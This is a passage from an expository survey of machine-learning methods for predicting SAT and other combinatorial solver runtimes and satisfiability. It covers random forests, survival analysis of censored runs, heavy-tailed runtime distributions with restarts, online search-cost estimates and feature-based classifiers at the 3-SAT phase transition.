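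The weights are the same for every instance, which is a problem when the training set mixes different kinds of instances. For example, if adding clauses makes puzzles harder but industrial formulas easier, a single weight for the number of clauses, fitted to both, will be wrong for each.

A *Gaussian process* bases its prediction on the runtimes of similar training instances. A common measure of the similarity between instances x and x′ is

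$$k(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\sum_l \lambda_l (x_l - x'_l)^2\Big),$$

where the fitted number λ_l determines how much feature l matters. The method also gives a variance, which is larger for an instance unlike any in the training set. An exact fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training instances, so Hutter and colleagues used an approximation built around 300 of them. A Gaussian process can follow curves that ridge regression misses, but it still applies one set of λs, and so one idea of similarity, to the whole collection.

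A *regression tree* divides the training instances in two by comparing one feature with a threshold, such as "more than 10,000 clauses". The fitting procedure chooses the feature and threshold that leave the log runtimes in each part as close as possible to that part's average, then divides each part in the same way. For a new instance, one follows the divisions to a small group and predicts that group's average. Small changes in the training data can produce a very different tree, so a *random forest* averages the predictions of many trees. Hutter and colleagues used ten trees and made them differ by considering only a random half of the features at each division.

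Random forests suit mixed collections of formulas because the first few splits in a tree can separate random formulas from industrial ones, for example, and later splits can then use different features for each group. Hutter and colleagues give this as the reason for the forests' success. A forest predicts an average of training runtimes, so its predictions always stay within the range of those runtimes. This prevents wild predictions, but it also means that a forest trained on runs of up to an hour can never predict two hours.

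### Accuracy on unseen instances

Hutter and colleagues tested these methods on 11 algorithms: five SAT solvers, four solvers for mixed integer programming (optimising a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers) and two for the travelling salesperson problem. The results cover 35 pairings of an algorithm with one of 17 instance sets, some of which are unions of others, although the abstract gives the number of instance distributions as 35. The researchers capped each run at one hour of processor time and counted runs that reached the cap as taking exactly an hour.

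They used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the instances into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The table shows some of the results. Each number is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual log₁₀ runtime.

| Solver and instances | Ridge regression | Gaussian process | Single tree | Random forest |
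|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, all competition instances | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| MiniSat, random competition instances | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| MiniSat, industrial competition instances | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| CryptoMinisat, industrial competition instances | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| CPLEX, varied mixed integer programs | 270,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Concorde, random travelling salesperson problems | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

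Random forests were the best method for every SAT pairing. Their advantage was large on the full set of competition instances, which mixes industrial, handmade and random formulas. A small neural network came second there, with an error of 0.62. On random travelling salesperson problems, which are all of one kind, ridge regression and the Gaussian process did slightly better than the forest. The absurd entry for CPLEX, a commercial solver, arises because ridge regression does not prevent extreme predictions, and it made them for a few unusual instances.

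An error of 0.47 in log₁₀ runtime corresponds to a factor of 10^0.47, or about 3. If a forest predicts 100 seconds, a typical error would put the true runtime at 34 or 295 seconds. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about two thirds of runs would fall between those times and 95 percent between 12 and 830 seconds. Ridge regression has an error of 1.01, so its typical range would be 10 seconds to 17 minutes. These ranges are wide, but MiniSat's runtimes on the competition instances varied by almost six orders of magnitude, so the forest removes most of the uncertainty. Even ridge regression was accurate enough for SATzilla, a program that picks a solver for each formula, to win competition medals.

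An engineer who can spare an hour can use the same figures to estimate roughly how likely a run is to take longer. If the model predicts 100 seconds and its errors are normally distributed, the chance of needing an hour or more is about 1 in 2,000 for the forest and 1 in 16 for ridge regression. The forest's figure is probably too low, because the forest makes some errors much larger than a normal distribution would suggest. Errors also vary between instances, so a useful probability for one formula would need a variance specific to that formula rather than an average error.

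Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on further instances from the same source, which is close to MacFie's standard of average performance over an instance distribution. If runtimes on those instances are easy to predict, the estimated error can be very low, and it then reflects the instances more than the method. On one set of mixed integer programs from sustainability research, a forest that used only trivial features, such as the problem's type and size, had an error of 0.02 for CPLEX, or about 5 percent.

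Cross-validation does not estimate a model's error on formulas from a new source. Competition collections often contain several formulas from the same generator or application, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. A random forest can then do well by recognizing these families and predicting the usual runtime for each, without learning anything about hardness that applies to a new family. Holding out whole families would better test whether the model generalizes. The models also predict runtime in seconds on the researchers' own machines for particular solver versions, so a new machine or version requires new timings.

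### The cost of better features

More computation usually gives a better prediction. Hutter and colleagues sorted the features by how long they take to compute and trained forests on sets that took increasingly long. The table below shows the errors, again in log₁₀ runtime, with the average time to compute the features in brackets.

| Solver and instances | Average solver run | Original size only | Cheap features | Up to moderate cost | All features |
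|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniSat, industrial | 1,146 s | 0.94 | 0.57 (24 s) | 0.55 (85 s) | 0.52 (231 s) |
| MiniSat, hardware verification | 834 s | 1.10 | 0.25 (11 s) | 0.21 (78 s) | 0.19 (136 s) |
| CryptoMinisat, industrial | 1,921 s | 1.10 | 0.73 (24 s) | 0.74 (85 s) | 0.72 (231 s) |
| MiniSat, software verification | 0.89 s | 0.25 | 0.09 (4.9 s) | 0.08 (34 s) | 0.08 (59 s) |

"Original size" means the number of variables and clauses, which take almost no time to count. For MiniSat on industrial formulas, predictions from these two numbers are typically off by a factor of nearly 9. Adding the features that are quick to compute, including those from the short probing runs, reduces this to less than 4. Another 207 seconds of computation reduces it only to 3.3. On every SAT set, the features that take up to a moderate amount of time to compute did about as well as all the features together,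 with no statistically significant difference.

Spending more time computing features improves a runtime prediction without any new data. How much time is worth spending depends on what the prediction is for. MiniSat solved every software-verification instance in under six seconds, so an engineer who wanted only the answer would do better to run the solver than to spend 59 seconds computing features. On the slowest industrial instance, the full feature set took around 6,000 seconds to compute, longer than the solver's own one-hour limit. Hutter and colleagues point out that slow features can still be worthwhile if they are computed once and reused many times, for instance while tuning a solver's settings.

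Leyton-Brown and co-workers found that models using five to ten features, chosen one at a time for their effect on accuracy, often predicted as well as models using the full set. But an expert has to think of each good feature and write the code to compute it. Hutter and colleagues needed separate lists of 121 features for mixed integer programs and 64 for the travelling salesperson problem.

### Mixing two models by the chance of satisfiability

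Finding a solution and proving that none exists are different tasks for a solver. In the 2004 work on random 3-SAT, models trained only on satisfiable formulas, or only on unsatisfiable ones, were simpler and more accurate than models trained on both. But nobody knows which of the two models to use for a formula before solving it.

In *Hierarchical Hardness Models for SAT*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown address this with a classifier that first estimates the probability that the formula is satisfiable. This estimate helps to decide how much weight each of the two runtime models gets. They believed this paper, which preceded their work with decision forests at the phase transition, was the first attempt to predict satisfiability with machine learning.

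The classifier is a form of logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Xu and colleagues tested it on random 3-SAT formulas with 400 variables at the phase transition, of which 50.7 percent were satisfiable. It classified 86 percent of new formulas correctly, and did just as well with only five features, four of them from local search. On formulas whose clause-to-variable ratio ranged from 3.26 to 5.26, it was 98 percent accurate, but a rule that only checked whether the ratio was above 4.26 was 96 percent accurate. The classifier was also 96 percent accurate on formulas about completing Latin squares (grids in which every row and column contains each symbol once), but only 73 percent accurate on formulas about colouring graphs.

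If s is the weight on the "satisfiable" model, the final prediction is

$$\hat{y} = s\,\hat{y}_{\text{sat}} + (1-s)\,\hat{y}_{\text{unsat}},$$

where each $\hat{y}$ is a predicted log runtime. It would be natural to set s equal to the classifier's probability, because the expected log runtime is an average over the two possibilities. This would be correct if each model gave the true average for its own kind of formula. But a model can be very wrong about formulas of the other kind, and one model may be worse in this respect than the other. For a solver called SatELite on the Latin-square formulas, the model trained on satisfiable formulas had an error of 1.49 over the whole test set, while the model trained on unsatisfiable ones had an error of 0.68. When the classifier leans only slightly towards "satisfiable", the second model is the safer choice. Xu and colleagues therefore fit a function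 that calculates s from the features and the classifier's probability together.

The table compares this *hierarchical* model with a single model trained on both kinds of formula. The last column shows the error that would result from always picking the better of the two specialised models.

| Solver and instances | Classifier accuracy | Single model | Hierarchical model | Perfect choice of model |
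|---|---|---|---|---|
| satz, random 3-SAT, varied ratio | 98% | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.329 |
| SatELite, Latin squares | 96% | 0.426 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| satz, random 3-SAT at the transition | 86% | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.343 |
| MiniSat, graph colouring | 73% | 1.022 | 1.024 | 0.682 |

The improvement depends largely on the classifier's accuracy. At the phase transition, a classifier that is right 86 percent of the time reduces the runtime error by less than 2 percent. With 73 percent accuracy, there is no improvement. Still, assigning a probability to a logical fact is useful in practice here, because it improves the runtime prediction, and a better classifier could improve that prediction further.

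Averaging the two predictions loses some information. Suppose a formula is equally likely to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and a solver would take about 10 seconds if it is satisfiable and about 1,000 if it is not. With equal weights, the hierarchical model predicts 100 seconds, which is unlikely either way. Someone deciding whether to stop the solver after a minute would find the two separate predictions more useful. Xu and colleagues found that runtime predictions tended to be more accurate when the classifier was confident, so its probability can help identify cases like this to some extent.

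### Larger collections and graph networks

Graph neural networks are an alternative to hand-designed features. A statistic such as the average number of neighbours discards most of a graph's structure, whereas a network can in principle learn which parts of that structure affect the runtime. Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *GraphBench* that the leading methods for predicting solver performance still rely on hand-designed features, most of them derived from the 2004 set. Their benchmark includes 107,866 SAT formulas and measured runtimes for eleven solvers. It supplies each formula as three kinds of graph, along with an updated set of the traditional features, so researchers can test networks, traditional models and combinations of the two on the same instances.

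Stoll and colleagues attach hand-designed numbers to the nodes of each graph, such as the number of Horn clauses in which a variable appears, so the comparison is not entirely between learned and hand-designed descriptions. Size is also an obstacle for the networks. The smallest version of the dataset has 69,596 formulas, with at most 3,000 variables and 15,000 clauses each, and Stoll and colleagues think the two larger versions are unlikely to be usable on current hardware. The median formula they collected from SAT competitions has about 118,500 clauses, so the smallest version leaves out most of the competition formulas, including many of the industrial problems whose runtimes people most want to predict.

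Probing features may also contain information that a standard graph network cannot compute. For example, such a network cannot distinguish the ring of six literals from the two rings of three, but a brief solver run immediately determines whether each formula is satisfiable.

The errors in this benchmark are not directly comparable with those of Hutter and colleagues. Both use the base-10 logarithm, but Hutter and colleagues count an unfinished run as taking the time limit, while Stoll and colleagues count it as taking ten times the limit. If a model predicts that a run will finish just under the limit and it doesn't finish, the error under Stoll and colleagues' method is at least 1, or a factor of ten, even if the solver was seconds away from an answer.

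Stoll and colleagues also warn that repeated runs of one solver on one formula can take substantially different times. If a solver makes random choices, they cannot be predicted from the formula's features, so even a perfect model of the formula would leave some error. This error comes from not knowing the random seed rather than from logical uncertainty, and a single recorded runtime per formula is not enough to determine how much of the total error it accounts for.

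## Runtime distributions and estimates revised during a run

Until someone picks a randomised solver's seed, part of the uncertainty about its runtime is due to chance, as with a die roll. Once the seed is known, or if the solver is deterministic, any remaining uncertainty is logical. In practice, knowing the seed rarely helps, because the only general way to find out the resulting runtime is to run the solver.

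The *runtime distribution* of a randomised solver on a formula gives the probability of each possible runtime. Researchers estimate it by running the solver on the same formula with many seeds. The distribution can be written as a *survival function* S(t), the probability that a run lasts longer than t seconds.

### Heavy tails and restarts

Many solvers have *heavy-tailed* runtime distributions, which means that S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Long-tailed* distributions are the heavy-tailed ones in which a run that has already lasted a very long time will almost certainly last another minute, or any other fixed period. Tuero and Buro (2020) explain in *Bayes DistNet* that one cause of heavy tails is a bad early guess. If the solver gives the first few variables the wrong values, it may have to search an enormous region that contains no solution before it corrects them.

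Suppose a solver takes 10 seconds on a formula with 80 percent of random seeds, because its first guesses are good, and 10,000 seconds with the rest. Its mean runtime is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,008 seconds, although no single run takes close to that time. A researcher who tries five seeds has about a one in three chance of seeing only fast runs and concluding that the mean is 10 seconds. For some heavy-tailed runtime distributions, the true mean is infinite, and the average of the measured runs keeps growing as the researcher adds more.

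The remedy is to stop any run that passes 10 seconds and start again with a new seed. This takes 1.25 attempts on average, or 12.5 seconds. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2001) summarises what Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved about such policies. If one knows only the runtime distribution, the best policy is to restart after the same time on every attempt. If one doesn't know the distribution, a certain sequence of gradually increasing limits is at worst a logarithmic factor slower. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) proves that restarts are useful for every long-tailed distribution.

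### Runs that reach the time limit

A training run is *censored* if it reaches the researchers' time limit, because its true runtime is then known only to be longer than the limit. Censoring is common. *Run2Survive* (Tornede, Wever and colleagues, 2020) lists 26 standard benchmarks for choosing between algorithms, and in one of them 73.5 percent of the runs reached the limit.

Take five runs, three of which finish after 10, 20 and 40 minutes, while two reach a limit of 60. Ignoring the unfinished runs gives a mean of 23 minutes. Counting them as 60 minutes gives 38, which is still too low, because both runs would have taken longer than that. *Survival analysis*, which statisticians developed for medical studies that end before all the patients have died, uses exactly what each run reveals. A finished run contributes the probability density f(t) of its runtime, and a censored run contributes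 the probability S(t) of lasting beyond the limit. The model is then fitted by maximising the product

$$\prod_{\text{finished}} f(t_i)\;\prod_{\text{censored}} S(t_i).$$

If the runtimes follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, then f(t) = λe^(−λt) and S(t) = e^(−λt). The product is largest when λ is the number of finished runs divided by the total running time. Here that is 3/190 per minute, so the estimated mean is 63 minutes. This estimate depends on the runtimes remaining exponential past the time limit, where there are no data. If the tail is heavier, the true mean could be far higher.

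Tornede and colleagues use random survival forests, which do not require choosing a curve. Each tree sorts the training formulas into small groups, as in an ordinary random forest. Within a group, for each time when a run finished, the method divides the number of runs that finished then by the number still going just before, and it adds up these fractions. For the five runs above, the sum up to 40 minutes is 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.78, so the probability that a run lasts longer than 40 minutes is e^(−0.78), or 46 percent. The method gives no estimate for times after the limit.

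*Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (Eggensperger, Haase et al., 2020) measured the bias from censoring on artificial functions with known true values. On one function with moderate censoring, neural networks had an error of 53.3 when censored values were treated as exact, 22.2 when those values were dropped, and 19.2 with the survival correction. On two of the four functions, dropping the censored values worked about as well as the correction.

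Another approach is to replace each censored runtime with a guess above the time limit, refit the model and repeat. In *Bayesian Optimization With Censored Response Data*, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2013) found that inserting the average predicted value makes the model overconfident, because it is then fitted to guesses as if they were measurements. They instead drew random values from the part of the predicted distribution above the limit, which preserved the uncertainty and gave the observed data a higher likelihood.

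The bias matters less when the goal is only to pick the fastest solver, since an underestimate can leave the ranking unchanged. For three of the older selection methods that Tornede and colleagues tested, treating a censored run as if it had finished exactly at the time limit worked best. The bias matters much more when estimating the probability that a run will take over an hour.

### Neural networks that predict a distribution

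A new formula has no recorded runs, so its runtime distribution must be predicted from its features. In *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017), Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter do this with DistNet, a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units each. The user first chooses a family of distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the runtime is normally distributed. The network takes a formula's features and outputs the parameters of one distribution in that family. Training maximizes the probability density that the network assigns to the observed runtimes.

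They ran five solvers with 100 seeds on each of thousands of instances, producing seven datasets. The score in the table is the average negative logarithm of the density that the forecast assigned to each observed runtime, with runtimes divided by the longest run on that instance. Lower is better, and the score is strictly proper, like the Brier score. A forecast spread evenly between zero and the longest run would score 0. The second column shows the score of a lognormal curve fitted directly to the test runs, and the third shows the score of the better of two random forests that predict the curve's parameters.

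| Solver and instances | Fitted to the test runs | Random forest | DistNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clasp, factoring | −0.35 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Saps, random formulas | −0.88 | −0.29 | −0.52 |
| Spear, Latin squares | −1.20 | −1.00 | −1.10 |
| YalSAT, Latin squares | −0.78 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
| Spear, graph colouring | −0.93 | 0.26 | −0.47 |
| YalSAT, graph colouring | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| LPG, route planning | −0.90 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

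DistNet was at least as good as the forests on every dataset. Its advantage of 0.10 on the Latin squares with Spear means it gave a typical observed runtime about 11 percent more density. On graph colouring with the same solver, it gave about twice as much density as the forests did, mainly because the forests did badly on formulas with very short runs. DistNet also needed less data. On the Latin squares with YalSAT, it did better with 16 runs per formula than a forest did with 100. But the datasets included only formulas that the solver always finished within the limit, so they left out the most extreme tails. DistNet also had no way to use censored runs.

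Tuero and Buro added one in Bayes DistNet, which also replaces each of the network's weights with a probability distribution, so that repeated predictions for the same formula differ more when the training data fit a wider range of weights. With only four runs per factoring formula, Bayes DistNet scored −0.05 and DistNet scored 0.22. With many uncensored runs, the two did about equally well. Tuero and Buro then took a formula that neither network had seen and shifted its features by up to eight standard deviations. DistNet's predicted range of runtimes stayed narrow, but Bayes DistNet's widened, as it should for a formula unlike any in the training set.

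### What 100 seconds without an answer implies

Elapsed time alone is enough to update a predicted runtime distribution while the solver runs. After t seconds without an answer, the probability that the run lasts at least s more seconds is S(t + s)/S(t). The table applies this formula to three distributions with a mean of 100 seconds: uniform from 0 to 200 seconds, exponential, and heavy-tailed with S(t) = (1 + t/100)^(−2).

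| Distribution | Chance of lasting over 100 s | Expected time left at the start | After 100 s | After 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 50% | 100 s | 50 s | (already finished) |
| Exponential | 37% | 100 s | 100 s | 100 s |
| Heavy-tailed | 25% | 100 s | 200 s | 1,100 s |

With the even spread, which has no tail, the expected time left falls as the run continues. With the exponential distribution, it stays the same however long the run has lasted. With the heavy tail, it grows by a second for every second that passes, and the chance of an answer in the next 100 seconds falls from 75 percent at the start to 56 percent after 100 seconds and 16 percent after 1,000.

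Whether to restart a long run depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the heavy tail comes from the random seed, a new run is expected to take 100 seconds and the current one another 200, so restarting is better. Restarting every 100 seconds would reduce the mean time to 67 seconds. If the solver is deterministic, a restart only repeats the same run. The distribution then describes runtimes across formulas that the predictor cannot tell apart, and a long wait is evidence that this formula is one of the harder ones.

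### Estimates from the search so far

When a model predicts a single runtime from a formula's features, its estimate is the same after an hour of searching as it was at the start. If it predicts a distribution instead, the estimate can be revised to account for the elapsed time. The search also provides further evidence, such as how much of the space the solver has already ruled out.

Donald Knuth proposed the oldest method of this kind in 1975. It estimates the size of a search tree by following one random path from the root to a dead end. If the path offers b₁ choices at the first step, b₂ at the second and so on, the estimate is 1 + b₁ + b₁b₂ + …, which would be the tree's exact size if every other path branched in the same way. For example, a tree whose root has two branches, one of which ends immediately while the other splits into two, has five nodes. A random path gives an estimate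 of 1 + 2 = 3 half the time and 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 the other half, so the average is five, the correct size.

The average is correct for any tree, but single estimates can be very poor. For example, a tree 20 levels deep has 41 nodes if one of the two branches at every split ends immediately. Half of the paths give an estimate of 3, and about one in 500,000 gives two million.

A running solver does not choose its paths at random, so a later method, the weighted backtrack estimator of Kilby and colleagues, averages over the branches the solver has finished. It weights each branch of length d by 2^(−d), the probability of reaching it by random choices. This works for simple solvers, but modern ones learn clauses, jump back over several levels and restart. In *Online Search Cost Estimation for SAT Solvers* (2018), which reports work from around 2008, Haim and Walsh adapted the estimator to MiniSat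 and compared it with a trained model. The model uses measurements from a short stretch of the search, including its depth, the length of the learned clauses and the tree estimate itself. Ridge regression then predicts the logarithm of the total number of contradictions the solver will meet. The table shows the percentage of predictions within a factor of two of the true cost, with restarts turned off.

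| Formulas | Tree estimate, 2,000 backtracks | Tree estimate, 35,000 | Trained model, 2,000 | Trained model, 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unsatisfiable | 12.7 | 38.9 | 92.0 | 96.7 |
| Random, satisfiable | 2.2 | 4.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |
| Software verification, unsatisfiable | 4.9 | 32.8 | 36.9 | 78.1 |
| Software verification, satisfiable | 3.4 | 21.8 | 40.7 | 49.1 |

Both methods improve as the search goes on, partly because the easier formulas are nearly finished by 35,000 backtracks. Satisfiable formulas are harder to predict because the search stops as soon as it finds a solution, with much of the tree unexplored. On the software formulas, some early tree estimates were too high by a factor of more than 2^1000. They typically improved sharply when the solver jumped back over an early mistake. On unsatisfiable formulas, this happened on average 72 percent of the way through the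 search. The trained model does much better because it was trained on other formulas from the same source, so its accuracy depends on the source staying the same.

Haim and Walsh trained separate models for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and, when they did not know which kind a formula was, took the geometric mean of the two predictions. In *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime* (2009), they used these predictions to choose between two settings of MiniSat early in the search. Compared with choosing at random, this reduced the total search effort by 10 to 17 percent on satisfiable formulas and slightly increased it on unsatisfiable ones.

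*Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (2026) describes a method that likewise works from the solver's log. It fits a curve to the number of open branches and to the gap between the best solution found and the best still possible. The method uses the curve to estimate how many branches are left to process, then converts that number into time using the solver's recent speed. It gives preference to estimates that put the run at least halfway to completion, which is a sensible precaution because early estimates of tree size can be badly wrong.

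These methods predict a single number. Horvitz and colleagues instead predicted the probability that a run would take longer than the median, based on the solver's first 1,000 choices. Their problems were partly filled Latin squares. In the experiment with the best results, they ran a specialised solver on the same square thousands of times with different seeds, so runtimes varied only because of the solver's random choices. The model classified 96.3 percent of new runs correctly, compared with 48.9 percent for a guess based on past runtimes alone, and the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the true outcomes was 87 percent. On ten other squares, accuracy averaged 81 percent. When every run used a different square, accuracy was 71.5 percent. For a general SAT solver on a single square, it was only 60.3 percent, and the geometric mean probability was 52 percent.

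Even moderately accurate forecasts can save time. With the best fixed restart limit, the specialised solver took 38,000 steps on average to solve the first square. It took 27,000 when each run was observed for 1,000 steps and abandoned if the model predicted that it would be long. The theorem about fixed limits assumes that one learns nothing from a run except that it has not finished, so this result doesn't contradict it.

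Horvitz and colleagues also trained separate models for runs that had already lasted some time. For one square, accuracy was 77.9 percent among runs that had passed 5,000 choices and 85.0 percent among those that had passed 11,000. Some of this improvement may be automatic, because the median run took about 18,000 choices, and the longer a run has already lasted, the more likely it is to be long.

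### Updating the probability that a formula is satisfiable

The same reasoning applies to the answer as well as the runtime. Horvitz and colleagues describe earlier work in which Horvitz and Klein updated the probability that a logical claim was true as a theorem prover worked on it without finishing. Suppose half the formulas from some source are satisfiable, and that within five seconds a search finds a solution to 80 percent of those but never proves a formula unsatisfiable. If the search finds a solution, the probability that the formula is satisfiable rises from 50 percent to 100 percent, and if five seconds pass without an answer, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17 percent. Five seconds of computation therefore lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.08, even though the formula was fully known from the start.

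*Circuit-Aware SAT Solving* (2025) uses this inference in a working solver. If a search that favours satisfying assignments finds nothing in five seconds, the solver treats the formula as probably unsatisfiable and switches to settings suited to such formulas. This reduced the average time from 166 seconds to 80 on a set of only unsatisfiable formulas. The result shows that the second settings are faster for unsatisfiable formulas, but it does not test the inference, which can be wrong only on satisfiable formulas that take longer than five seconds.

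## Predicting satisfiability from a few simple features

Xu and colleagues wanted to know how well a classifier could predict satisfiability with no search at all. Their earlier classifier was 86 percent accurate, but its features included results from short solver runs. These runs sometimes solve a formula outright, and even five seconds of search without a solution is evidence about the answer. The researchers had also tested only one formula size at the phase transition, so the method might have worked only on formulas small enough to solve anyway, with accuracy falling towards 50 percent on larger ones. Their 2012 experiments left out these probing features and covered a wide range of sizes.

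### The experiment

They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables in steps of 25. At every size they chose the number of clauses so that about half the formulas would be satisfiable, and in most of the sets the satisfiable share was within one percentage point of 50%.

To find out which formulas were satisfiable, they ran the complete solver kcnfs07 on each one for up to ten hours. It failed to settle 2 of the 575-variable formulas and 117 of the 600-variable ones. They then ran a local-search program on each of these 119 formulas five times, for ten hours per run, and it found no solutions. Ten hours was more than 100 times as long as the program had needed for any 600-variable formula it could solve, so they counted all 119 as unsatisfiable.

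Local search cannot prove that a formula has no solution, but the presumption that the 117 unsolved formulas have none is probably right. If most of them had solutions, about 60 percent of the 600-variable formulas would be satisfiable, which is far from the proportion at smaller sizes. The results up to 550 variables do not depend on this presumption. Xu and colleagues give the solver's median time at 600 variables as ten hours, which is also the time limit, but the true median must be lower because the solver finished 883 of the 1,000 formulas within the limit.

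The classifier used 61 features: 29 statistics of graphs drawn from the formula, 13 measures of balance between positive and negated literals, 7 of size, 6 of closeness to a Horn formula and 6 from linear programming. None of them is enough to solve a formula. Computing all 61 took about 41 seconds for a formula with 550 variables, nearly all of it spent on the linear program.

For each size, the researchers trained a forest of 99 decision trees on 60 percent of the formulas and tested it on the rest. They trained each tree on its own random sample of the training formulas and chose each split from only six or seven randomly selected features. They repeated the procedure with 25 random divisions of the formulas and reported the median accuracy.

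That accuracy ranged from 68.2 percent at 200 variables to 76.2 percent at 575. Errors in both directions were about equally common. Of the 210 pairs of sizes, the forest did significantly better on the larger size in 133 and significantly worse in 21. These counts overstate how certain the differences are, because the 25 accuracies for each size come from splitting the same 1,000 formulas. Still, accuracy averaged 70.9 percent for the ten sizes up to 325 variables and 73.4 percent for the ten from 375 up, a gap that sampling error alone would rarely produce. Accuracy does not fall over this range and probably rises slightly.

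### Two features that carry most of the signal

Xu and colleagues then tried every set of one, two or three features, and added more one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Features | 100–325 variables | 375–600 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Slack variation | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| Slack variation and sign imbalance | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Best three | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| Ten | 69.7 | 72.8 |
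| All 61 | 70.9 | 73.4 |

The same pair of features had the highest test accuracy in both groups of sizes. The two groups have no formulas in common, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though picking the best of nearly 38,000 feature sets by test accuracy would normally overstate the accuracy of the one chosen.

*Slack variation* comes from the linear program, the relaxed problem in which a variable can take a fractional value $v_i$. Among the solutions that give every clause a total of at least 1, the program looks for the one with the largest total over all clauses. If variable i occurs $P_i$ times without negation and $N_i$ times with it, that total is

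$$\sum_i N_i + \sum_i (P_i - N_i)\,v_i .$$

The program therefore pushes each variable towards the value that makes most of its occurrences true. Without the constraints, every variable with unequal counts would end at 0 or 1. The constraints rule out these majority choices when they would leave some clause with no true literal, and some variables then take fractional values.

A variable's slack is its distance from the nearest whole number, $\min(v_i, 1 - v_i)$. The feature is the standard deviation of the slacks divided by their mean. It is 0 if every variable is at ½, 1 if half the variables are at whole numbers and half at ½, and 3 if nine in ten are at whole numbers and the rest at ½. A high value tends to mean that the majority choices mostly worked and only a minority of variables got stuck. This may be why high values go with satisfiable formulas, though Xu and colleagues do not explain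 the connection.

*Sign imbalance* is simpler. It is the average over all n variables of how unequal the two counts are:

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_i\left|\frac{1}{2} - \frac{P_i}{P_i + N_i}\right| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|P_i - N_i|}{P_i + N_i}.$$

A variable at the phase transition occurs about 13 times on average. If nine of those occurrences are positive and four are negated, its imbalance is 5/13, or 0.38. Setting it to true satisfies nine clauses and leaves four for other variables to satisfy. If the split is seven to six, either value leaves about half of the clauses for other variables to satisfy.

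### A tree with three leaves

The simplest version of the classifier is a single decision tree, which the researchers trained on the two features using 25,000 extra formulas with 100 variables. They allowed a group to split only if it contained at least 10,000 formulas, which left a tree with two tests. The first is whether slack variation is above average for formulas of that size. Formulas that fail this test go to the second, which is whether sign imbalance is more than 0.165 standard deviations above its average.

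| Slack variation | Sign imbalance | Prediction | Correct, across the 21 sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Any | Satisfiable | 60–70% |
| Below average | High | Satisfiable | About 50% |
| Below average | Average or low | Unsatisfiable | 70–80% |

The tree was right more than 65 percent of the time at every size. In the middle row the two features point in opposite directions, and the prediction is no better than a coin flip. A forecaster could do better by using the observed frequencies as probabilities that a formula is satisfiable, about 65 percent in the first leaf, 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. Given where the cut lies, half the formulas probably reach the first leaf. If so, about 20 percent must reach the second and 30 percent the third for half of all formulas to be satisfiable. The Brier score would then be about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a constant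 forecast of one half. The signal is weak but steady across sizes, even though the tree learned only from formulas a solver finishes almost instantly.

The method does use some information from the larger sizes. Before applying a tree or forest to formulas of a new size, Xu and colleagues rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among formulas of that size. This matters because a feature's spread can change with formula size. By a rough calculation, the average sign imbalance of a random formula is about 0.23 at any size, but its standard deviation falls from about 0.018 with 100 variables to 0.007 with 600, because differences between variables average out. An imbalance of 0.24 is therefore ordinary for a formula with 100 variables but fairly high for one with 600. The rescaling requires a supply of formulas from the same generator, but they don't have to be labeled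 as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. With rescaling, the forest trained on the 25,000 small formulas did about as well at every size as forests trained on that size, and often better.

The full forest's vote was also related to the solver's runtime. Lopsided votes, which were nearly always right, tended to go with short runs of kcnfs07, and close votes with long ones. Close votes were more common, although somewhat less so among larger formulas. The forest's prediction is therefore least informative on the formulas where skipping the search would save the most time.

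### Harmless clauses and the width of the transition

Xu and colleagues conjectured that the three-leaf tree's accuracy stays above some fixed number greater than 50 percent however large the formulas become. Nobody appears to have proved or refuted this. A proof would not conflict with P ≠ NP, because the tree can be wrong about a third of the formulas and does not prove that its predictions are correct.

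Vorobyev's preprint described it as unknown whether the 3-SAT transition settles at a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, reports later proofs from 2026, first by the mathematician Gaia Carenini and then by OpenAI, that it does so for every fixed clause length of three or more. The tree's prospects depend less on where the transition happens than on its width, which is the number of clauses one must add to lower the chance of satisfiability from, say, two thirds to one third.

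Wilson proved in *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* (2002) that for n variables this width is at least of order √n. The proof uses harmless clauses, which Wilson calls bystanders. If a clause contains a variable that appears nowhere else, setting that variable can satisfy the clause without affecting any other. When the clauses of a formula with slightly too many to be satisfiable are added one at a time in random order, the order of the other clauses determines which of them makes the formula unsatisfiable. The total number of clauses added by then also depends on how many bystanders came earlier. Bystanders make up a fixed share of all clauses, so random sampling makes that number vary by order √n, and the point at which the formula becomes unsatisfiable must vary at least that much.

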